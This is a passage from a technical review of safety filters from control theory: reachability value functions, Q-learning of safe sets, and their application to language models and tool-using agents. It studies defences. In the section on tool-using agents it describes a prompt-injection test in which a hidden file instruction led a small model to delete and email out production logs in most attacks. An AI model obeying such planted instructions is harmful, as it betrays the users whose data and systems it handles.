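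### Learning from single steps

*Q-learning* stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

(1 − γ) m(s) + γ min { m(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The car from the first section coasts for one second at 20 m/s and goes from 50 to 30 metres from the wall. If the learner already estimates the value of the best action at 30 metres as −10, and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.4. The learner can therefore mark coasting at 50 metres as a fatal mistake without knowing the braking formula or crashing this time.

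The estimate of −10 must come from earlier crashes or data about them, though, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator unless crashes do little damage.

Fisac and colleagues first checked their Q-learning results against known analytic or numerical solutions. They then used value learning and policy-gradient methods to learn safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. The largest of these systems have far too many state variables to solve on a grid, so the researchers could not check those results against a grid computation.

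Later researchers have reused the equation widely. For example, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted update of this type to vehicles. A program cannot compare every action when actions are continuous, so researchers have used actor-critic algorithms, as *CrossSafe* describes. In these algorithms, one network learns Q and another learns to pick the action with the highest Q.

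### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

A robot can usually stay safe by standing still, but most robots must also reach a destination. Hsu and colleagues extended the method to *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must reach a target set without entering the failure set first.

Solving the reach and avoid problems separately doesn't work. A robot might be able to reach the target by one route and avoid every obstacle by another, but have no route that does both. Conversely, an aircraft that will eventually run out of fuel is outside the safe set, but it may still be able to reach a runway in time.

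Let t(s) be a second margin, positive inside the target and negative outside. With signs chosen so that a positive V means success, the equation is

V(s) = min { m(s), max { t(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

The inner maximum records the best approach to the target so far, and the outer minimum overrules it if the system has failed on the way. The discounted version again gives the present state a weight of 1 − γ:

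V(s) = (1 − γ) min { m(s), t(s) } + γ min { m(s), max { t(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

Discounting now errs on the side of caution, because an episode that ends before the robot arrives counts as a failure. Suppose all obstacles are far away and the robot passes through states with target margins −3, −1 and 1, reaching the target at the third. The first state scores 0.42 with γ = 0.9 but −1.5 with γ = 0.5, so the lower γ rejects a state from which the robot would have succeeded. These are the values from the earlier chain with the signs reversed.

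Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, the discounted reach-avoid set lies inside the true one and grows towards it as γ approaches 1. They also prove that Q-learning finds the discounted solution if there are finitely many states and actions and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

The first experiment compared reach-avoid learning with ordinary RL. A point that drifts steadily upwards and can steer only left or right had to reach a box without touching three obstacles. The ordinary learner received a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 1, it did reasonably well, but it often passed close to the obstacles and finished with a lower success rate than the reach-avoid learner. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid learner. In another layout, with two thin obstacles, the ordinary learner kept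 hitting them from starting points directly below. The reach-avoid learner has no collision penalty to tune because its objective directly encodes the requirement to reach the box without hitting an obstacle.

Harder tasks exposed the limits of the neural network. Hsu and colleagues compared its predictions with what happened when the learned policy ran in simulation:

| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
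|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car that turns tightly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Steering a car that turns widely | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender, both cars | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

A false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails. The theorem rules out false successes for the exact solution of the equation, because discounting makes the set too small, but the network only approximates that solution. With six variables, the approximation errors easily outweighed the safety margin from discounting.

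### Training on the differential equation

In 2020, Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which uses a neural network but not trial and error. In continuous time, the safety equation becomes a partial differential equation that relates the change of V over time to its slope in each state variable. As Hsu and colleagues explain, methods of this type sample random states and times, measure how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjust the network to reduce the error. V equals the margin at the end of the time horizon, and training spreads this information to earlier times.

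The known values at the final time determine the solution, so the method needs no discount factor and doesn't shift the boundary of the safe set. But it requires knowing the dynamics, which appear in the differential equation. As with learned certificates, training checks the equation only at sampled points, and small violations can add up to a large error in V over a long horizon.

### Discounting without moving the boundary

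The 2019 equation can misjudge a state because it averages a positive margin now with a negative value later. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount by multiplication alone, building on a value function from Jason Choi and colleagues. A margin t steps away counts for γ^t of its size, and V is the lowest of these discounted margins under the best policy. El-Hajj and colleagues work in continuous time and mainly discuss reaching a target, but they note that the same results hold for avoiding one. In discrete steps, the avoidance version is

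V(s) = min { m(s), γ × max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so the value of a state from which failure is unavoidable stays negative however small γ is. In the three-state chain, the first state scores −0.81 with γ = 0.9 and −0.25 with γ = 0.5, and both scores have the correct sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction and that its only fixed point is the value function of the corresponding HJ problem. In their numerical tests, the results agreed closely with standard HJ solutions, including on the position of the boundary.

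When the horizon is infinite, the boundary is exact, but V no longer measures how safe a state is. The discounted margins of the parked car are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, which approach zero, so its V is zero, as it is for every state that can stay safe forever. Distant dangers are also hard to tell from safety. With γ = 0.9, a state 50 steps from a failure with margin −1 has a V of about −0.005, which a neural network with a typical error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from zero, although an exact computation can. A finite horizon gives safe states positive values again but ignores everything beyond it. The paper also assumes that there is no disturbance, so it does not address the game against the worst case.

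*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) preserves the exact reachable set in another way, using costs that add up over time as in ordinary RL. The system receives a negative cost whenever it is inside the target set and zero cost elsewhere, so its total cost is negative exactly when it has entered the target set, with or without discounting. The paper proves that the value function is negative at exactly the states from which the system can reach the target. Its experiments compare learned values with a numerical solution on one classical benchmark.

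### Looking further ahead on humanoid robots

Even with the right equation, learning one step at a time can be too slow. Suppose somebody pushes a robot and it falls 60 steps later. Each update carries information about the fall back by one step, so that information must pass through 60 imperfect estimates before it reaches the moment of the push.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer stretch of the recording for each update. It picks a random number of steps n and takes the lowest margin within those n steps. With probability δ^n, it also includes the network's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch. The parameter λ sets the average length of the stretch to 1/(1 − λ) steps, which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 2 for λ = 0.5.

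In the 2019 equation, γ must be below 1 to make the solution unique and close to 1 to make it accurate. This formulation separates the two requirements, since any δ below 1 makes the solution unique and the result becomes accurate as λ approaches 1.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first trained a walking policy and then taught a network to predict from each state whether that policy would fall or get hit by a ball. The table shows how often the network called a state safe when a failure was in fact coming:

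| Test | One-step method from 2019 | λ-Reachability | Training on complete recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, slopes and stairs | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The last column is an ideal for comparison, because complete recordings that show whether the robot stays safe permanently are rarely available outside controlled tests.

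The new method improves on the 2019 method because it looks further ahead. With λ = 0, it learns from one step at a time, as the 2019 method does, and in simulation on flat ground it missed 47.4% of the dangerous states, almost as many as the 2019 method. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, which is a particular disadvantage for a method that passes information back one step per update, so the 2019 method might do better with more training.

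On the real robot, the new method still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. In the pushing test, λ = 0.5 was slightly better than 0.99, perhaps because noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict. The network only evaluates an existing policy, so it can raise an alarm but doesn't find the actions that would prevent a fall. Chen and colleagues leave that step to future work.

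### One value function for the task and for safety

A policy that ignores safety may keep triggering its safety filter. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine the task and safety in a single value function. Fisac is one of the authors. They learn the safety value of the current policy with the 2019 equation and use it as a cap on the task value. When γ is close to 1, the joint value of an action is roughly

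min { reward now + joint value of the next state, safety value }

Suppose a fast route has a task value of 8 but a safety value of −2, while a slow route has a task value of 5 and a safety value of 6. Their joint values are −2 and 5, so the agent takes the slow route. If the fast route had a safety value of 3, the agent would still take the slow one, even though both routes are safe. The agent's choice therefore depends on the scaling function that the method includes to convert metres of margin into units of reward.

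The policy depends on the joint value, the safety value depends on the policy, and the joint value depends on the safety value. A small change in one can cause a jump in another. Rao and colleagues deal with this by updating the safety value much faster than the joint value, and they prove convergence for systems with finitely many states. On simulated control tasks with neural networks and adversarial disturbances, they report nearly zero safety violations after training, which is a good result but falls short of the zero violations guaranteed in theory.

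### What a neural network gives up

A reachability filter guarantees safety only if the sign of V is right in every state. A network that is off by 2 metres can assign a V of 1 metre to a car whose true V is −1 metre, and the filter will then let the car drive on until it is too late to stop. As with the Lyapunov networks, nobody knows how large the errors can be, and the convergence proofs apply only to tables with a separate entry for each state and action.

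More training helps only up to a point. Ganai and colleagues note that learning V takes many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier as they learn more, which makes it hard to guarantee safety after a limited number of attempts.

One statistical remedy is to draw states at random from those the network classifies as safe and simulate the learned policy from each. If 3,000 simulations in a row end without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of such states lead to failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million simulations. If some simulations fail, the engineer can raise the threshold above V = 0 and repeat the test with new states.

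Such a test covers only states drawn the same way as the sample. In operation, a learner that keeps exploring up to its limits will spend much of its time near the boundary of the safe set, where small errors in V are most likely to change the sign of V. The failure rate there may be much higher than the average.

The other remedy is a predictive filter, which checks each action in simulation. Hsu and colleagues use the learned policy as the filter's fallback and treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". In the steering tasks, the filter reduced false-success rates from 6.6% and 7.9% to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

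The zero depends on a perfect simulator and doesn't hold for games against an opponent. In the task with two cars, simulating the attacker's policy against the learned defender shows only that the attacker beats that defender, not the best possible one. Hsu and colleagues therefore had the defender try all 59,049 sequences of ten moves. In 33% of the sampled states from which the attacker had won, at least one of these sequences stopped it.

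Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, build the safety check into the training. They start with a small region around a resting point and use a quadratic Lyapunov function to certify that a linear controller keeps the system safe there. RL then trains a backup policy to bring the system into this region quickly and without failing on the way. As in other predictive filters, simulation checks the backup policy during operation, so the policy needs no certificate of its own.

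In a second phase, RL trains the task policy with a final layer that changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the backup available. The policy trains with this layer, so it can adapt to the corrections. In tests on keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor with 10 state variables through a loop, the method was safe in 100% of cases and outperformed all the alternatives tested.

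Q-learning can compute a safe set without the system's equations, but Yun and colleagues need those equations to guarantee the result. Their proof also assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the controller acts fast enough for checks at separate moments to cover the time between them.

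## Safety filters for language models and software agents

The theorem behind safety filters requires a fallback policy and a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the next action, but it does not require positions or speeds. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed applying the theorem to AI systems that talk to people. Both authors are roboticists. Jaime Fisac was the first author of the Berkeley papers on quadrotors and on learning safe sets, and Andrea Bajcsy has published with Claire Tomlin on predicting how people move.

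### A conversation as a dynamical system

In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child takes a metal one, and a few steps later the bowl is in the microwave. Telling the child to take a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented this. Checking each sentence by itself would not flag "take a bowl", just as a collision check would not flag the car 30 metres from the wall.

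No driver can save the car, but the chatbot could still ask whether the bowl is metal before it mentions the microwave. "Take a bowl" is already a mistake if the child may put the bowl straight into the microwave, because the chatbot then gets no later chance to intervene. If the child will wait for the next instruction, a filter that acts only when necessary can let the first answer through.

Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat the person as the disturbance, as the wind was for the quadrotor. The state z is the AI's internal representation of the conversation so far, the action a is its next output, and h is whatever the person says or does in response. V satisfies the same equation as for the quadrotor, with h in place of the wind, except that the equation now includes an average over what the AI observes.

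The range allowed for h matters as much as the range of the wind did. If the user might do anything with an answer, the chatbot cannot share even a recipe that calls for a knife. Designers can exclude some behaviour, such as knowingly causing harm. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate the user's plausible responses that remain.

The failure set contains violations of the person's *needs*, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish needs, which are constraints that must hold at every moment, from *values*, which they treat as an objective to maximise. Most current training adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer, which makes safety part of the objective rather than a constraint.

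Designers can write some needs down as rules. Others would have to come from common sense, a user's feedback (about a severe allergy, for example) or a user's behavior. As anecdotal evidence for common sense, the paper presents GPT-4's response to a conversation in which a chatbot helps someone make popcorn while their parents are out. The response included a warning that the bowl and plate might not be microwave-safe.

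The paper extends the filter theorem to this setting, but the extended theorem guarantees only that the AI never enters a state that its own representation classifies as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that produces a racist remark and cannot detect the effect on the user. This chatbot harms the user while remaining in its safe set.

### Learning failure from pictures

Bajcsy's group first tried learned representations on robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nobody can write useful equations for loose sweets in a soft bag, so they replaced both the dynamics and the margin function with neural networks.

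The dynamics came from a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into an internal representation and predicts how each action will change it. For the margin function, the researchers labelled the images in which sweets had spilled and trained a classifier on the labels. They then learned V with the discounted safety equation from 2019, using the world model as the simulator. Roboticists call the result a *latent safety filter* because "latent" is the usual term for such representations.

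The team first tested the idea on a simulated vehicle and an obstacle, where a grid computation gives the right answer. From 250 starting states that were truly safe, the policy learned from images avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, and a policy learned from exact positions avoided it in 246. In another run, the researchers left all right turns out of the training data. The filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error was cautious, but if a world model's training data lacked a certain kind of spill, the filter could classify unsafe states as safe.

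For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. The filter reduced the share of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a spill-prone policy, but about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had one. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly computed value function V would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their equation also averages over the predicted next states, whereas HJ reachability uses the worst one.

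A filter of this kind handles only the failure it was trained on. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, add a plain-language description of the constraint as an input, so that one filter can serve users with different requirements. Their filter reduced violations but generalized only partly to constraints that were not in the training data.

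### Three filters for text and tools

Three later projects worked on language models rather than robots. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025), the latter of whom had developed DeepReach with Tomlin, try to stop a model from producing offensive text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, train a filter called ReGuard for agents that drive, shop or give advice. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify a filter for agents that use software tools.

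Each project fills the roles from control theory differently:

| | Karnik and Bansal | Pandya and colleagues | Baheri and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the model's internal representation of the latest token | an encoding of the text the agent has received | the answers to a few yes-or-no questions |
| Action | a small change to that representation | a piece of text, such as a steering choice | a type of tool call |
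| Dynamics | the language model writing the next token | a simulator | probabilities estimated from logs |
| Failure set | text that a classifier rates as offensive | a collision, or a cart over budget | an irreversible harmful call |
| Disturbance | none | random, and averaged | every agent that obeys the filter, and every set of probabilities that fits the logs |

### Steering a model away from offensive text

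A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its exact state includes stored numbers for every earlier token, so the state grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal approximate this state using only the numbers that represent the latest token at the model's 20th layer. This is an approximation because two conversations with nearly the same numbers there could still continue differently. They remove the disturbance by having the model always pick the most likely next token.

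A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. If the classifier gives 0.8, the margin is −0.3. A small network then learns V, the lowest margin the text will reach if the language model continues without interference. A negative V therefore predicts offensive text from the unaided model, whereas for a robot it means that no policy can prevent the failure.

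When V falls below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the representation and applies the one with the highest V. Nothing guarantees that any of these changes is good enough.

With Llama2-7b, a model from Meta, the monitor correctly classified 98.5% of the offensive completions and 75% of the harmless ones. Two earlier methods based on control theory did far worse, with one flagging nearly everything and the other almost nothing. But most completions are harmless, so the monitor would still raise many false alarms. On one test set, 14% of Llama2-7b's completions were offensive. At these rates, 1,000 completions from that set would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. The filter would therefore interfere with more harmless texts than offensive ones, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of minimal intervention.

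The team tested steering on five models, using prompts that had led to offensive text. With the filter, between 54% and 85% of the new responses were inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 30% to 48% for the better of the two earlier methods. However, the classifier that supplied the training signal also graded the results, so the filter may partly have learned which offensive text the classifier misses. The text also became less coherent, and one steered response included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

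It is also unclear how much reachability analysis contributed. Karnik and Bansal tried a simpler version that labels every point in a text with the text's final score and uses no Bellman equation. Its steering results were within 7 percentage points of the full method on four models, though much worse on the fifth (29% against 54%). The simpler version may have come close on the four because the classifier rates the whole text so far. An insult in the middle is still part of the text at the end, so the final score is usually a good guide to the worst one. In a driving problem, by contrast, a car's final position does not show whether it scraped a wall earlier.

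### Training on consequences

Companies already use programs called *guardrails* to block language model prompts and answers classified as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues object that these classifiers learn from labels on text, although the harm lies in what happens afterwards. They also argue that blocking is not always safe, since a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent driving refuses to steer towards open road.

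ReGuard measures failure in the outside world. Depending on the task, its safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, or the budget minus the total in the shopping cart. ReGuard fine-tunes a small language model with Q-learning and the discounted safety equation so that the model's scores for possible outputs estimate future safety. The same network can then serve as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

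In the driving test, a program described the scene in words, and the agent chose between turning left, turning right and going straight. Each fallback policy first drove on its own for whole trips:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy that receives the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
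| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy with exact information, using only text. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, because GPT-5 had no training on the task and hardly any time to reason. The policy trained on ratings of single actions is a more useful comparison. Its success rate rose from 44.4% to 81.9% when the ratings came from the policy with the exact state, which accounts for later consequences. Learning from single actions works well if somebody already knows V, which reachability analysis is designed to compute.

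ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its fallback. The monitor rejected only 56% of the actions that would lead to a failure the fallback could not prevent. The filter theorem does not apply here because it requires the monitor to reject all such actions. The monitor did accept 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover.

The researchers also tested the same filter, ReGuard, on three other language models that drove the car. They compared it with a retrained version of the LlamaGuard guardrail, which predicted whether the next action would cause an immediate collision and stopped the run if so. The LlamaGuard version had the fewest failures, because the simulation ended before the crash, but no more safe arrivals than using no guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy to it hardly helped, because the alarm came too late to recover. ReGuard had the most safe arrivals with all three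 models. This is the best evidence in these papers that the monitor and fallback need to be matched to each other.

The shopping task has the same structure without any physics. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart contains items at $30, $25, $20, $10 and $5, and the agent can remove two of them before checkout. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $35. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the best it can then do is remove the $30 item, which leaves $55. Removing the $5 item brings the total closer to the budget but makes the budget impossible to meet.

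In the test, the agent could remove up to five items. ReGuard kept seven of eight starting carts within the budget, and so did GPT-4o without special training. Three small Llama models each kept four or five within it. Eight carts are too few to show much about which method is better, but the result suggests that a capable general model may not need a trained fallback for familiar tasks.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the test measured how well it worded the advice. Safe arrivals rose from 45% to 64%, and from 26% to 42% for a driver that responded only to urgent advice. With that driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. Tailoring advice this way is useful in a car, but Bajcsy and Fisac had warned in 2024 that people could use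 systems trained on human reactions to manipulate users.

### A certificate for agents that use tools

Many agents act by calling software tools, for example to delete a file or send an email, and some of these calls can't be undone. Developers also replace the underlying language model every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes useless. Baheri and Wei therefore certify the filter and treat the model as unknown, much as Perkins and Barto did with their learning agent.

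Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. Four such facts give 16 states. For each state, the filter lists the permitted types of call, which always include HALT, a call that hands control to a person.

V is now a probability. V_k(s) is an upper bound on the chance of irreversible harm within the next k calls. It is 1 in states where the harm has already happened. In other states V_0 is 0 and

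V_k(s) = max over permitted a of [ max over p of Σ p(s′) V_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here p stands for the probabilities of the next state and ranges over all values compatible with the logs. The maximum over a covers every agent that obeys the filter, including a malicious one, and the maximum over p covers errors in the estimates.

Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, and the harmful one never occurred in the logs. If the estimates for 100 combinations of state and call must all hold together with 95% confidence, the formula still allows a 2% chance of harm after 10,000 recorded uses and a 20% chance after 100. If a call has fewer records than the engineers planned for, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on a list they drew up. The logs therefore have to cover normal work but don't need to include accidents.

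An algorithm starts by permitting everything and removes calls until V for the whole task is within a risk budget ε. The final guarantee has two layers:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over the contents of the logs, any agent that obeys the filter causes irreversible harm in the task with probability at most ε.*

Baheri and Wei first checked the certificate on a grid where they knew the true probabilities. It put the risk at no more than 7.2%, while the exact worst case was 0.9%. They also built new filters from 200 independent sets of logs, and the true risk was below the certified limit every time.

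The next test used a simulated file system, with δ and ε both set to 5%. The logs covered 4,000 tasks performed by a careful scripted agent that never came near the harmful sequences of calls. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent did harm every time. The robust filter stopped the adversary and forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. Forbidding every combination with fewer than ten records was also safe, but ruled out 80% of all combinations.

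The same filter then supervised the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the tasks, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% without the filter, while none of the 1,050 tasks run with it ended in harm. Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked the deletions without lowering the model's success rate on the task.

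The guarantee depends on the chosen facts containing everything relevant to what happens next. Let η be the largest total change, summed over all outcomes, that earlier events can make to the probabilities of the next state. Over T calls, the certified risk can rise by up to Tη/2. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file system was 0.08, which is within the noise. If it were real, ten calls could add 0.4 to the risk, eight times the budget. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected a problem, but they stress that such a test can only refute a set of facts, never certify one.

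The proof covers every choice of permitted calls, so greater capability alone would not invalidate it. A more capable agent might, however, find effects that the description leaves out. For example, if a permitted "write" can create a script that deletes files when it runs later, the filter needs a fact or a type of call to represent this.

### How much of the guarantee is left

Combining detection with recovery works for text and tools as well as for robots, and even simple recovery can help. When Baheri and Wei's filter blocked a call, it prompted the agent to try again. One of the Qwen models then obtained the confirmation it had skipped, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. Handing over to a person is a good last resort for file operations, but not for ReGuard's car.

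The worst-case guarantee is mostly lost when these methods are applied to language models and software agents. The quadrotor's failure set depended only on its height, which is easy to measure. Karnik and Bansal define failure as text that a classifier labels offensive, and they acknowledge that this leaves out misinformation and encouragement of self-harm. ReGuard's failure sets are as clear as the quadrotor's, but only because its tasks take place in simulators that calculate the outcome. Pandya and colleagues call reliable simulators an open challenge for many kinds of agent. No simulator can predict what a reader will do with medical advice over the next year. Baheri and Wei still consider the worst case over agents, but their method describes the world with only a handful of facts, and engineers must still list the harms that matter.

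Conformal prediction can give learned filters a probabilistic guarantee by setting an error margin from a separate sample of cases. *CrossSafe* lists several projects that use it this way. The *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* uses this kind of correction to shrink the learned safe set of a simulated race car by a small margin. Four of five training runs then produced filters that were safe in every trial, and the fifth was safe in 94%. Such margins are valid only for cases like those in the sample, but people who attack a language model look for cases that nobody has sampled. In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac expected statistical assurances to be the strongest available for the foreseeable future, and they noted that these still allow very rare events with dramatic consequences.

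A filter also needs a fallback that reliably produces a safe output, but language models do not always respond to control as intended. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit, developed at Apple, for measuring how controllable a model is. It treats a dialogue as a control system in which the user's prompts are the actions, and estimates which outputs those prompts can reach. If there are ten categories of output, 104 random samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every category that has at least a 5% chance of occurring.

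In one test, a user asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality and corrected them over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach every level from at least 90% of the opening messages. With five examples, two could, but they often overshot the target even after being told the size of the error. Larger models did better. Cheng and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, opening messages and measure of the output. The estimates also treat any outcome below the chosen probability as negligible. That is reasonable for the style of a story, but safety filters are largely meant to prevent rare outcomes.

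## What made the transfer from control theory work

Perkins and Barto had a working combination of Lyapunov functions and RL by 2002, but the methods of Berkenkamp et al., Fisac et al. and Chow et al. date from 2017 and 2018. A good explanation of why the transfer worked should also account for this delay of about 15 years.

Reference lists give a rough idea of how little research on safe learning appeared between 2004 and 2011. Of the 21 works on safe, robust or risk-averse learning that Berkenkamp and colleagues cite in their related work section, two appeared before 2004, two between 2004 and 2011, and 17 between 2012 and 2017. Researchers prefer to cite recent work, which exaggerates the contrast, but two works in eight years is still very few.

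Five explanations seem plausible: the two fields share an equation, the safety part can be kept separate from the learning part, some people knew both fields, researchers shared test systems and software, and funders and conferences brought the fields together. Papers, theses, staff profiles and grant documents provide some evidence on each, but no controlled comparison exists. Failed attempts rarely lead to papers, so a factor present in every known success may have been just as common among the failures. The dates are the best test available, because anything already in place in 2002 cannot explain the delay by itself.

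### One equation in two fields

RL researchers explained the connection to control engineers early on. At the American Control Conference in Boston, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented RL as a kind of adaptive optimal control, in which a controller must minimise a cost without knowing the dynamics in advance. They focused on Q-learning, which came with proofs for one class of these problems. Kushwaha and Biron still introduce RL to control engineers in much the same way.

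Both fields work with value functions, so a control result can become a fairly small change to an RL algorithm. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the learner's total future cost as their Lyapunov function. Chow and colleagues used a baseline policy's expected constraint cost plus some slack, which standard RL methods can estimate.

Akametalu's 2018 thesis documents borrowing in the other direction, from RL to control theory. Its last main chapter examines contraction in HJ reachability, then in the discounted sums of RL, and then introduces a discounted version of reachability. An earlier chapter updates safe sets by temporal differencing, the RL technique of using each prediction to correct the one before it.

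The two kinds of function do not match perfectly, and the trouble comes from discounting. Lyapunov's argument needs V to fall at every step. If V is the total future cost discounted by γ, the Bellman equation gives

V(next state) = (V(s) − cost of this step) / γ

When costs are discounted by a factor γ, the value function V falls on a step only if the step costs more than (1 − γ)V. If V = 20 and γ = 0.9, that threshold is 2, so a step that costs 3 lowers V to 18.9, while a step that costs 1 raises it to 21.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues used discounted costs in their pendulum test, so their value function was only a candidate Lyapunov function, and they had to confirm on a grid that it fell. Reachability had the opposite problem, since its equation lacked the discount that RL algorithms needed.

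The papers clearly show that researchers used the shared equation, and it made the later methods easier to build. But something else must explain the timing of those methods, because the equation was already available in 1991 and Perkins and Barto did not use it for their certificate. They derived their Lyapunov function for the pendulum from its mechanical energy, separately from the costs that the agent was learning to predict.

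### Leaving the learner alone

A control engineer can also put a safety mechanism around a learner without knowing how the learner works. In 2000, Perkins and colleagues remarked that nothing in their designs required RL. Any rule of thumb that seemed to work could replace the learner, and the guarantee would still hold. Fisac and colleagues later made this independence from the learning method one of their three aims for safe learning.

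The separation between proof and learning algorithm has lasted. A proof that depended on the details of Q-learning, the algorithm used in the 2000 experiments, would not have lasted as long. The quadrotor experiments used a policy-gradient algorithm. The 2026 certificate for agents that use software tools treats the language model as unknown, and no such model existed when the first of these theorems appeared.

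It is not a feature of every successful transfer, though:

| | Is the certificate a value function from RL? | Does it leave the learner unchanged? | Test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto, 2002 | no | yes, apart from its list of actions | simulated pendulum and robot arm |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | yes | no | simulated pendulum |
| Fisac and colleagues, 2017 | no | yes | real quadrotors |
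| Chow and colleagues, 2018 | yes | no | simulated grid |

Each of these four cases used either the shared equation or a separate supervisor. Using the learner's own value function as the certificate required changing the learner, so researchers who left the learner unchanged had to get a certificate from another source.

The hard part in 2002 was that experts had to design both the certificate and the controllers by hand. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that it is unclear how to find such safe policies. This difficulty may be one reason few people took up the early method, although nobody seems to have recorded trying it and giving up.

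### People who knew both fields

All three of Perkins's degrees are in computer science, not control engineering, and his doctorate under Barto was on safety in AI, according to his Ottawa Hospital Research Institute staff profile, *Theodore Perkins*. On his own web page, *Andrew G. Barto*, Barto says that his research is on learning by machines and animals, and that he found it "immensely gratifying" to help establish links between RL and stochastic optimal control.

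Stability was an unlikely interest for this laboratory. Its work on RL goes back to Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist who persuaded the Air Force to fund the programme in Amherst. A controller that returns a system to its resting point does something very like homeostasis, the tendency to keep things the same. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that Klopf rejected homeostasis as the main idea for understanding biological systems.

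The laboratory had some contact with people who thought about control. In 1994 Barto had co-written a paper on robot motion planning with Satinder Singh, Roderic Grupen and Christopher Connolly. Their robot had two Lyapunov functions and could move in any blend of their downhill directions without hitting an obstacle. Perkins and Barto warn that such blends do not work in general, since a blend may lose the useful properties of both functions. They also discuss Matthew Kretchmar's 2000 thesis at Colorado State University, which combined RL with robust control for partly unknown dynamics but allowed only limited kinds of learners and systems. So by 2002 more than one group had thought of combining RL with control theory.

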